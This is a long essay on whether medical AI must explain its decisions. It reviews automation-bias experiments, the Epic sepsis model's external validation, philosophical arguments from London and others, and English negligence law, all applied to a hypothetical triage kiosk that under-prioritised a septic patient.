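The clinicians in Jabbour's study showed automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described this bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that it arises because people with several things to do give less attention to whatever a machine seems to be handling, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts.

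Wrong suggestions can greatly reduce clinicians' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. These results show that experience offers only partial protection, but they don't predict what would happen in a clinic, because real systems may be wrong less often and may not begin with a perfect run.

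An explanation should counter automation bias by giving the clinician something to check, but it can also make the bias worse. A nurse with thirty people waiting can check a ranking by examining the patient, which takes several minutes, or by reading the software's reasons, which takes seconds. A nurse who only reads the reasons may feel that someone has already done the checking. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people given long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without closely checking whether they are accurate or logical.

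Wrong AI advice can still mislead clinicians who have been trained to use AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. They worked on six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice for half of the physicians, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Since both groups had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Cinà and colleagues recommend better training and compare explanations to p-values, which researchers often misuse but haven't abandoned.

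### Higher accuracy without more errors caught

Several experiments have found that explanations make clinicians more accurate, but this doesn't have to mean that the clinicians caught more mistakes. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, clinicians accept 85% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. They are then correct on 68 of the 80 questions the AI got right and 14 of the 20 it got wrong, or 82 in all. If explanations make the AI more persuasive, clinicians might accept 95% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones. They would then be correct on 76 and 11, or 87 in all. Their accuracy would rise by five points even though they caught 11 of the AI's errors instead of 14.

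*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest benefits from explanations, so its results may not be typical. In the experiment, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and a scan. One group had no AI. The others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis. The list gave no significant benefit over having no AI.

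Seeing GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning doesn't seem to have helped radiologists reject its wrong diagnoses more often, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps physicians identify the AI's errors. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those who saw only the diagnosis and a few accompanying words did so 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether those words were correct. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did accept correct diagnoses a little more readily, and GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75%).

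The advantage remained after one statistical adjustment for GPT-4's accuracy. It disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, but this also removed the cases where advice could make the most difference. GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, so a different set of cases might have changed the result.

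Radiologists were much worse at catching errors with the list of five diagnoses. When its first suggestion was wrong, they gave that diagnosis in 63.3% or 80.0% of cases, again depending on the explanation. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, which discourages people from thinking of a sixth possibility. Triage software that listed muscle strain, a slipped disc and three other causes of back pain could similarly discourage a nurse from considering a kidney problem.

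Dermatologists also gained from explanations in their own vocabulary. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each judged 16 magnified images of skin lesions, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles. They first worked with an AI that gave only a diagnosis, and later judged the same images with an AI that also named and marked the visual feature behind its diagnosis. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the scores for melanomas and for moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

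Because everyone saw the explanations second, practice may account for some of the gain. The dermatologists also disagreed with the AI slightly less often with explanations, in 95 of the 753 readings covered by the eye-tracking analysis, compared with 109 before. This is consistent with explanations helping mainly by making good advice more persuasive. An earlier experiment by the same team found no significant gain, but it displayed every explanation the system produced, including low-confidence ones, while this one displayed only the explanation with the highest confidence.

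Heat maps have had mixed results. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy was 79.1% with a black-box AI and 83.8% with an explainable one. Both groups had the same disease detection rate, 90.4%, so the explanations seem to have prevented false alarms without helping the radiologists find more disease. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

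### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Many newer medical systems support their answers with quotations from guidelines and textbooks. A quotation comes closer than a heat map to what the middle form of the rule requires, because a doctor can read it and judge whether it justifies the answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when doctors do this.

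Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and then made a final choice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own mistakes and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Physicians could be misled in the 48 decisions where they had started out right and the AI was wrong. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. No passage could have established the AI's answer, since it was wrong. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that would settle the question, and that physicians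 didn't reliably notice when that evidence was missing.

These numbers are small, and the experiment didn't vary the citations at random. The physicians rated each passage after seeing the AI's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have rated the citations more generously. No group saw answers without citations, so it is unclear how many of the 15 physicians' reversals would have happened without them.

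Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who expects the middle form to work as a safety check. The physicians had relevant expertise, read the evidence and explicitly judged it, which is more than most busy clinicians would do. Judging the citations helped overall. Physicians were more likely to correct their own mistakes when they thought the evidence supported the AI, but the same judgement misled them when a wrong answer came with a passage that looked relevant. In the triage case, the software might cite a guideline saying that most back pain in people who can walk doesn't need urgent treatment. The statement would be true and a nurse who checked the guideline would find it quoted accurately, but it wouldn't apply to a woman with a fever.

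### Who benefits, and what else might help

Experiments have produced mixed results on how experience affects the benefit of explanations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experts no significant benefit. The 2025 melanoma experiment found no link between years of practice and the size of the gain. In skin diagnosis experiments described in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), explanations made lay people more prone to automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Both kinds of result could be true, because beginners have more to learn from a good explanation but less knowledge to recognise a bad one. If a hospital used the kiosk's explanations as a reason to put junior staff on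 triage, it would lose the people most likely to overrule the kiosk.

The format of the explanation matters too. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* also reports a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues, in which radiologists became more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the patient's own X-ray than with explanations that used typical examples. But across the wider literature, explainability has a less consistent effect on clinicians' performance than some other factors. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, compared four commonly studied factors and found more consistent effects for the AI's correctness and clinicians' existing attitudes to AI than for expertise and explainability.

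Changing how clinicians use the advice may protect patients better than adding explanations to it. "Cognitive forcing" designs make people stop and think, for instance by requiring their own answer before they see the machine's. The kiosk's software could hide its ranking until the nurse had entered a priority, and call a second nurse if the two differed widely. However, Spitzer and colleagues cite research suggesting that advice improves diagnosis more when it arrives before a physician has formed a view. Recording an answer first also didn't stop physicians in the citation experiment from abandoning it.

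A nurse also needs the time and authority to disagree. *From model failure to system harm* draws on recent arguments that clinicians provide meaningful oversight only if they have the knowledge to judge the output, the mental space to think about it, and the power to intervene. At 18:10 in a crowded department, a nurse might have had ten seconds for each ranking. With so little time, a nurse might not read an explanation that helps a radiologist with no time limit.

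### Checking at the time and reviewing afterwards

Most of these experiments used vignettes or selected images, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Participants could not examine anyone, ask another question or come back an hour later to see whether the patient looked worse. They also saw errors from the AI far more often than they would with a good system in daily use. These differences could make the results look better or worse than real practice. People may be more careful when a patient's life is at stake, but they may also stop checking after a system has been right for months.

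Evidence from actual use is scarce. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 review, assessed 20 studies of imaging AI used at the bedside or in clinics. Fifteen didn't mention explainability, only two showed explanations to users, and none measured whether explanations changed a clinical decision.

The withholding rule is mainly about explanations that people examine after the event, and none of these experiments tested those. Participants judged what to do about a patient, with and without explanations. Nobody gave reviewers a set of past AI decisions, some of them faulty, and measured whether explanations helped them find the faults. Mock-jury experiments involve judgements after the event, but those judgements are about liability.

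Reviewers may not respond to explanations as Jabbour's clinicians did. A reviewer has days instead of minutes, can ask for the model to be run again with different data, and usually knows that something went wrong. Knowing this is an advantage, but it also creates a risk of hindsight bias and might lead the reviewer to blame whatever the explanation lists first. A fluent account of why back pain seldom needs urgent care might instead persuade a review panel that priority 4 had been reasonable.

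A hospital group could test fairly cheaply whether explanations help by having clinicians review several hundred of the software's old rankings, including some for patients who later proved to be seriously ill, without seeing the outcomes. Half of the clinicians would see the software's explanations, and half would see only the records and the rankings. The hospital group would then count how many bad rankings each half caught and how many good ones it wrongly rejected. Asking the clinicians whether the explanations had helped would not be enough, since clinicians who say they are sceptical of AI advice have still relied on it in practice.

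## Is it enough that the system has been shown to work?

To run that experiment, the hospital group would have to find out how often the software's rankings were wrong. Many critics of the withholding rule care more about that error rate than about any explanation. They say the hospital should use the software if it is right often enough, and that no explanation would make it safe otherwise.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

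The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known version of this argument in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. London thinks such cases are normal in medicine. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand most of what affects it. Doctors understand much less about the body, so they often learn that a treatment works long before they learn why.

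Medical theories also have a poor record. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, and it took a series of trials to show they were wrong. Another trial gave large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. Researchers stopped it early because those people were getting more lung cancer, and dying more often, than those who took neither. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval.

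London concludes that careful testing is a better reason to rely on something than a plausible account of how it works. Choosing a less accurate model because people can follow it puts patients at risk. London argues that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless someone can show that it benefits patients in some other way.

The pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk is a difficult case for this view, because it would have passed the usual accuracy tests. London replies that the model was right about what its data could show, which was how often asthmatic patients died under the usual care. The mistake would have been to use that prediction to decide who could go home, because nobody had tested it for that. London would therefore limit each system to the tasks it has passed tests for, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.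 This describes the mistake well, but somebody still has to notice that the two tasks are different. The researchers in the 1990s noticed because one of their models had produced a rule they could read.

Beyond a good accuracy score, London wants developers to test a system on several datasets, compare it with current care in trials that track patient outcomes, and keep auditing it once it is in use. The hospital with the kiosk had no results from its own department, so it couldn't cite London in its defence.

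### What the drug comparison leaves out

New drugs normally go through trials in patients before doctors can prescribe them, but many AI tools have never been tested this way. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) pointed to a lack of evidence that even the most accurate medical systems had improved patients' health. This is a good objection to hospitals that use the aspirin comparison to excuse an untested product, but it doesn't apply to London, who wants the trials.

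More seriously, the comparison confuses not knowing how a treatment works with not knowing why a patient was given it. A doctor who prescribed aspirin in 1950 couldn't say how it relieved pain, but could say why a particular patient was getting it. The patient had a headache and had never had a stomach ulcer, and aspirin had helped other people with headaches. Nobody can say why the kiosk gave a particular patient the priority it did.

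A supporter of London could answer that the kiosk corresponds to the drug and the hospital's decision to use it to the prescription, which the hospital can explain by pointing to the test results. But a doctor prescribes for one patient at a time and can leave out those who shouldn't have the drug. When the hospital switched on the kiosk, it in effect prescribed it for everyone who would come in.

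That matters because test results are averages, and an average can hide a group of patients for whom the system is worse. Suppose that out of 1,000 seriously ill people, triage nurses would wrongly send 100 to wait and the kiosk would send 60. Suppose also that 50 of the 1,000 have a kidney infection that feels like back pain, and that the nurses miss 5 of them and the kiosk misses 20. The kiosk is much better overall, but it misses four times as many people like the woman who died. The hospital would do best to use the kiosk and send everyone with back pain to a nurse, but the totals wouldn't reveal the need to do so.

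London accepts that patients in the clinic often differ from patients in trials. Doctors adjust for age, other illnesses and anything else that seems relevant, often going beyond the evidence, but nobody does this for a patient at the kiosk.

### Do critics ask more of software than of doctors?

Doctors' judgements are partly opaque too. Hatherley and colleagues quote John Zerilli and others, who observe that people are often mistaken about their own motives and hide this by inventing reasons afterwards. Some writers conclude that clinicians should worry no more about an opaque system than about a colleague's advice or their own thinking. On this view, requiring explanations only for software's decisions is a double standard.

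Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. They point out that doctors call an illness idiopathic when they don't know its cause, and that doctors also diagnose by exclusion, settling on one condition because they have ruled out the others. Blackman and Veerapen cite estimates that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms, and that about half of the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion alone. Yet the literature contains no discussion of whether patients with an idiopathic diagnosis can give informed consent to treatment.

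Like the aspirin example, these mostly concern ignorance of the body. A doctor who diagnoses by exclusion can list the conditions she ruled out and the tests she used, and a colleague can point out anything she missed. A committee that writes a guideline can admit that a recommendation rests on opinion.

A better example for the critics would be the experienced nurse who thinks a patient "looks wrong" but can't say why. Hospitals rightly act on such judgements. But others, including a coroner, can question the nurse, and the nurse's blind spots affect fewer people. If one nurse takes back pain too lightly, the nurse on the next shift may not, whereas every kiosk running version 4.2, in any hospital, would make the same mistake on every shift.

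This is a good reason to ask more of software than of a nurse, but that doesn't have to mean asking for explanations. More thorough testing would also help, and London argues that software is easier to test and improve than a clinician's judgement.

### What changes when no clinician checks?

Blackman and Veerapen complain mainly that defenders of explainability often confuse unexplained AI with automated decision-making. They also object to the assumption that clinicians who use AI use nothing else. They have in mind a clinician who consults a black-box model alongside the examination, the test results and the guidelines, and is free to disagree with it. The clinician can then explain the final decision without explaining the model, and a patient who objects can challenge the clinician's reasons.

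Much of the debate deserves this complaint. In Holm's breast cancer case, for instance, the doctor seems to have little to go on except an opaque system's ranking of treatments. A real doctor would also know the size of the tumour, the patient's family history and what the guidelines recommend, and could discuss all of that with her.

But the withholding rule concerns automated decisions, and Blackman and Veerapen, though critics of mandatory explainability, largely agree with the rule's supporters about those. They conclude that arguments from fundamental rights and procedural fairness "compellingly preclude the use of autonomous black boxes". They would therefore not allow the kiosk to run as it did.

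Not all of their reasons support that conclusion. If good test results are enough to justify relying on lithium, it's not obvious why they would stop being enough when no nurse is present. The difference has to come from what the nurse would have done. A clinician can notice that a patient is unlike the people in the tests, weigh the output against everything else, and give the patient somebody to appeal to. A hospital could replace part of this without explaining the model, by programming the kiosk to refer unusual patients to a nurse and putting up a sign telling people how to ask for a second assessment. The case for a complete ban weakens as the hospital provides more of these safeguards.

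The fairness argument is also weaker for diagnoses than for queues, because a patient who doubts an eye test can have a second examination. On its own, then, the argument gives less reason to ban an unexplained eye test than an unexplained triage kiosk.

A clinician may also be a weaker safeguard than Blackman and Veerapen suppose. They argue that explanations won't help clinicians correct a system's errors, citing research in which clinicians struggled to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones. The same difficulty could keep a clinician from catching those errors. A hospital that relies on this safeguard should count how often its nurses overrule the software and how often they are right.

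### Accurate systems and healthier patients

Hatherley and colleagues apply London's phrase "lethal prejudice" to the opposite view. They argue that a blanket preference for accurate black boxes over slightly less accurate interpretable models may also be a lethal prejudice, because an accurate output helps a patient only if people respond to it well.

Clinicians may not accept a system just because it has been shown to work. People often reject an algorithm's advice even after watching it perform well, especially if they are experts themselves or find the system opaque. This is called algorithm aversion. A better system that doctors ignore may therefore help patients less than a worse one that they use. Some clinicians also want something other than accuracy. In a study by Carrie Cai and colleagues, some pathologists saw the AI's job as pointing out suspicious areas for them to examine,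 and one said it didn't have to be very accurate.

Most of this argument doesn't apply to the kiosk, because there is no clinician to distrust its output. Full automation therefore removes one of the main practical reasons for preferring an interpretable model. But a correct output may still not lead to a better result for the patient. If the kiosk had given the woman priority 2, she would have benefited only if a nurse was free and recognised sepsis in time. The tests at the two other hospitals counted missed patients but didn't show whether anyone lived longer because of the software.

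Critics and supporters also disagree about whether hospitals must choose between accuracy and interpretability. Blackman and Veerapen argue mathematically that they must, because interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best interpretable model cannot be more accurate than the best model of any kind. That is true, but hospitals choose among the few products on the market, and the best of those may well be interpretable. Hatherley and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that the trade-off is often a myth for data with meaningful features, such as a patient's age or pulse. Developers who can read a model find and fix mistakes in their data, which can make the next version more accurate than a black box. If Rudin is right, the makers of a triage kiosk would seldom face London's dilemma, although the makers of an X-ray system might.

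Hatherley and colleagues object only to the assumption that the more accurate system must be the better choice. They don't want to ban black boxes, and they expect some to bring large benefits.

### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic sepsis model shows what can happen when hospitals rely on reported results. Epic, which supplies records software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems, released the model in 2018. The model was advisory. It recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score was high. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

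Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis during 2,552 of these stays (7%). The table shows the results when a score of 6 or more counted as an alert.

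| Measure | Result at Michigan |
|---|---|
| AUC | 0.63 |
| Sepsis cases with an alert (sensitivity) | 843 of 2,552 (33%) |
| Stays without sepsis that had no alert (specificity) | 83% |
| All stays with an alert | 6,971 of 38,455 (18%) |
| Stays with an alert in which the patient had sepsis | 12% |
| Sepsis cases with an alert but no timely antibiotics | 183 of 2,552 (7%) |

The last row shows how little the model added. Most of the sepsis patients it flagged received timely antibiotics anyway. The alerts could have made the biggest difference in the other 183 cases. To find them, staff would have had to check about eight patients for each case of sepsis, even if they responded only to a patient's first alert. Rechecking patients every time the score was high, to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours, would have taken 109 evaluations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation.

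Epic's figures differed from Michigan's largely because the two defined sepsis differently. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a report from the university's health policy institute (IHPI), Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at about the time they recognised it. Singh's team used a clinical definition and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Singh adds that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that mattered to patients.

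Epic disputed the study, according to Healthcare Innovation, saying the Michigan team had set a low threshold for alerts, which would produce more false alarms. But a low threshold should also have caught more of the sepsis, and the model still missed two-thirds of it. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. More relevantly, Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that had linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. London and Hatherley both care about this kind of outcome, although something else at Prisma might have caused the reduction.

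Other hospitals also got results below Epic's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the sepsis model, covering 922,754 patients, and found an overall AUC of 0.65. One of those studies covered nine hospitals, where the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Epic's model for predicting patient deterioration came closer to the company's own results, scoring 0.79 in outside tests and 0.80 in Epic's.

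The case clearly supports London's side. Outside researchers found the failure by comparing the software's scores with patients' outcomes, without needing an explanation of any alert. If the software had given a sensible reason for each alert, hospitals might have trusted it for longer.

It also gives the rule's supporters some evidence. The Michigan results appeared three years after the model's release, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it. Yet a clinician reading through the model's inputs and their weights could have questioned at least one likely fault before the first alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, say that the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor may have contributed to its poor performance. Doctors give antibiotics to patients they already suspect of having an infection,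 so a model that counts antibiotics is partly predicting what the doctor already thinks. The model was a form of logistic regression, the same readable method that the pneumonia researchers chose in the 1990s. It wasn't especially complex, so if outsiders couldn't read it, that was because it belonged to a company.

Epic's second version, released in 2022, is harder to interpret than the first. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems and found that it outperformed the first version at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures. London would expect accuracy to rise as models become harder to interpret, but Epic had also fixed problems with the old model's methods, so the added complexity may not explain all of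 the improvement.

Even the better model needed very different alert thresholds at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its alert at a score of 14 out of 100 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to set it at 37, so a patient with a score of 20 would have triggered an alert only at Michigan. At those settings, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. The model also can't produce a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and the kiosk doesn't take blood. At Michigan, the researchers had to leave out 30% of sepsis cases because of this requirement. The study didn't measure whether the new model saves lives.

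Doctors and nurses were still looking after the patients whose cases Epic's model missed, but nobody is looking after a patient the kiosk ranks as able to wait. A hospital that wants to rely on results alone should therefore require better results from an automated system than from an advisory one, and should obtain those results in its own department before it removes the nurse.

### Justifying a decision that nobody can explain

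Some writers look for a position between demanding explanations and settling for good results. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that people can trust a model they don't understand as long as it is reliable and its use is justifiable. (Babic and Cohen also co-wrote the 2021 article in Science that warned against relying on AI explanations.)

Their argument depends on a distinction between motivating reasons, which actually move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. In one of their examples, John gives blood because he thinks he has caught a disease and knows that the donation service will test for it. His motive explains what he did but doesn't justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk. Post-hoc explanations of AI systems are meant to give motivating reasons but, in their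 view, fail to do so. They think people affected by automated decisions are owed normative reasons instead.

They compare this to an American appeals court, which examines the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion and usually doesn't ask what the judge was actually thinking. Understanding a process also doesn't always make people trust it. They imagine a simple, fully transparent system for allocating organs that marks patients down for driving a red sports car. Everyone would distrust it because they could understand the rule.

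For a patient waiting for a kidney, a justification might cite how badly he needs it, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how many healthy years it would probably give him. It would also have to respect some limits, such as never taking his race into account. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu want people to do this reasoning because they doubt that software can settle which values should come first. They don't think every automated decision needs a justification. The case for one is strongest for sensitive decisions about scarce resources, and in some other cases people might get one only if they apply for it.

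Emergency triage rations doctors' time, so the daughter should be able to get a justification. But the hospital would find it much easier to justify using the kiosk than to justify giving priority 4 to a woman with a fever and a fast pulse. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu allow a justification to rest on the process, the outcomes or both, and say that the right choice will depend on the context. The hospital could therefore justify using the kiosk without justifying the woman's priority, which is what the daughter asked about.

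The comparison with appeals courts also has a weakness. A trial judge writes an opinion when deciding the case, and the appeals court can overturn the decision if the opinion is bad. The kiosk produced only a number, so someone at the hospital would have to write the opinion after the woman's death, and would have an interest in making it persuasive.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu allow an exception for extreme cases. If someone showed that the trial judge had taken a bribe, the judge's real motive would matter. A hidden fault in a model, such as the asthma rule, can matter for a similar reason. It might produce hundreds of decisions that good reasons support, and reviewers who looked only for good reasons would miss it.

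Justifiability is close to the middle form of the withholding rule, except that people rather than the software supply the medical reasons. It works well for judging a decision afterwards but less well for deciding which decisions to withhold, because a ranking with no good reasons for it looks the same as any other until somebody checks, and the hospital had removed that check.

### When the hospital explains instead of the model

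Another proposal is that institutions should give an explanation when none is available from the model. Theunissen and Browning named this idea in a 2022 paper on "institutional explanations for medical AI".

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu give a reason to take seriously the idea that it is enough for a system to have been shown to work. People take acetaminophen without knowing how it works because it has gone through trials and because they believe regulators and their doctors care about their safety. Trust in a medical product usually depends on the institutions behind it. Babic and his colleagues add that institutions can abuse that trust or receive more of it than they deserve.

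An explanation from the hospital could help the daughter more than a list of the model's weights. The hospital could tell her who decided to do without a nurse's check, what evidence they had, how many other feverish patients the kiosk had ranked too low, and what has changed since. That would explain why nobody looked at her mother all evening, though not why the kiosk assigned her priority 4.

Such an explanation is limited by what the hospital itself knows. In 2020, a hospital using Epic's first sepsis model could truthfully have told a grieving family that the company reported an AUC of up to 0.83 and that hundreds of other hospitals used the same product, without knowing how many of its own sepsis patients the model missed. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations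 were still using the first version in August 2025, three years after the company released a better one.

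## Can a decision be defended in court without an explanation of the model?

If the hospital's account doesn't satisfy the daughter, she can sue. An inquest would establish how her mother died, but only a civil court can order the hospital to pay compensation. To win a negligence claim in England, she would have to prove that the hospital owed her mother a duty of care, that the care fell below a reasonable standard, and that this caused the death. She must show that each is more likely than not. The lack of an explanation of the model makes little difference to the duty of care, but it can affect the other two elements.

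### Who answers for the software

The hospital owed the woman a duty that it can't pass to the company that made the kiosk. Lawyers call such a duty non-delegable, because a hospital may hand over the work but stays responsible for the care. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a non-binding statement on how English law deals with harm from AI. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes the statement's example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care it undertook to provide. The same reasoning should apply to triage.

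If a nurse had made the mistake, the hospital would have been liable as the nurse's employer. Software has no legal personality, so, as Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Final Legal Statement On Liability For AI Harms* explains, nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does. According to an article on the legal database i-law, if nobody had double-checked the AI, a patient could argue that the trust was negligent in choosing the supplier. This would be a last resort, because the patient would have to prove it from the supplier's evidence and the trust's audit data. The patient could also rely on the trust's non-delegable duty.

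### What counts as reasonable care

English courts use two decisions to judge whether medical care was negligent. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy, which the hospital gave without a relaxant drug or restraints. He lost because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted that practice at the time. In *Bolitho* (1997), which concerned a child who died after doctors did not insert a breathing tube, the House of Lords specified that the supporting opinion must have a logical basis. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, stresses that a doctor's wrong choice is not negligent if it was reasonable.

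Courts apply these tests by hearing experts on what competent practitioners would have done. In the triage case, the daughter's lawyers could ask the experts about the hospital's decision to let rankings stand unchecked. The hospital would cite the tests in which the software missed fewer sick patients than nurses did. The lawyers would reply that the hospital never tested the software in its own department, and that real emergency departments with check-in kiosks still have a nurse confirm each priority. None of this evidence concerns how the model reached priority 4, but the comparison with other departments could seriously damage the hospital's defence, because *Bolam* protects people who do what their colleagues do. Berz accepts that a standard based only on custom can penalise a beneficial innovation, but thinks *Bolitho* allows the argument that the customary practice is out of date.

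The lawyers could instead ask about the ranking itself. The panel of outside triage nurses could say whether any responsible colleague would have made her wait. The hospital has a defence if some would have, for sensible reasons, even though nobody knows why the software ranked her as it did. If none would have, an explanation of the model is unlikely to help the hospital.

The lack of an explanation hurts the hospital most when the ranking departs from a protocol. According to Berz, clinicians who follow recognised guidance usually have good evidence that they acted reasonably, while those who depart from it need an explanation to avoid an inference of negligence. Suppose the department's protocol tells staff to check anyone with a fever and a fast pulse for sepsis within 15 minutes. A nurse who ignored it could at least try to say why. If the software ranked such a patient as able to wait,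 the hospital could report the ranking but could not give a reason for it.

The outcome could depend on which of the two decisions the court examines. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a clinician who reasonably relied on an AI tool that turned out to be wrong. The defence will argue that the clinician breached no duty and that the claim therefore fails. A hospital might make the same argument about its own reliance on well-tested software. But Clyde & Co think a trust is unlikely to escape its non-delegable duty by arguing that the tool was defective. If they are right, the daughter may have to show only that her mother's triage was poor, without proving that anyone was careless in buying the kiosk. No reported English case seems to have settled the point.

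### Proving that the delay killed her

To prove causation, the daughter must show that proper triage would have got her mother to a clinician sooner and that earlier treatment would probably have saved her. The second question is purely medical. If experts say the mother had an 80% chance of survival with antibiotics at 19:00, the daughter should succeed on this point. If they say 45%, the claim fails in England, even if the delay cut that chance to 10%. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, note that France, Italy and many American states allow compensation for a lost chance of recovery.

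Opacity is a bigger obstacle if the daughter blames something other than the ranking, such as the hospital's failure to test version 4.2 locally. She would then have to show that testing would have exposed a fault that affected her mother. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce expects experts to be able to fill some of these gaps by experiment. The hospital's reviewers ran such an experiment when they changed the main complaint from "back pain" to "fever" and the priority jumped. If they then re-ran the model on a year's patients and found dozens of cases like the mother's, the daughter could argue that any competent test would have found them too.

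Nobody can run those experiments if the maker has deleted version 4.2, but a court may hold the missing evidence against the hospital. In *Keefe* (2010), an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise assessments, so the Court of Appeal judged the worker's evidence generously and the employer's sceptically. Berz argues that courts could treat missing AI records in the same way, so that whoever uses a black box can't "hide inside it". In *Shawe-Lincoln* (2012), however, the court refused to draw an inference from a missing call log because nobody had been under a duty to keep it. The hospital would argue that it had no duty to keep a working copy of the model, and neither law firm's list of what hospitals should preserve for an inquest includes one.

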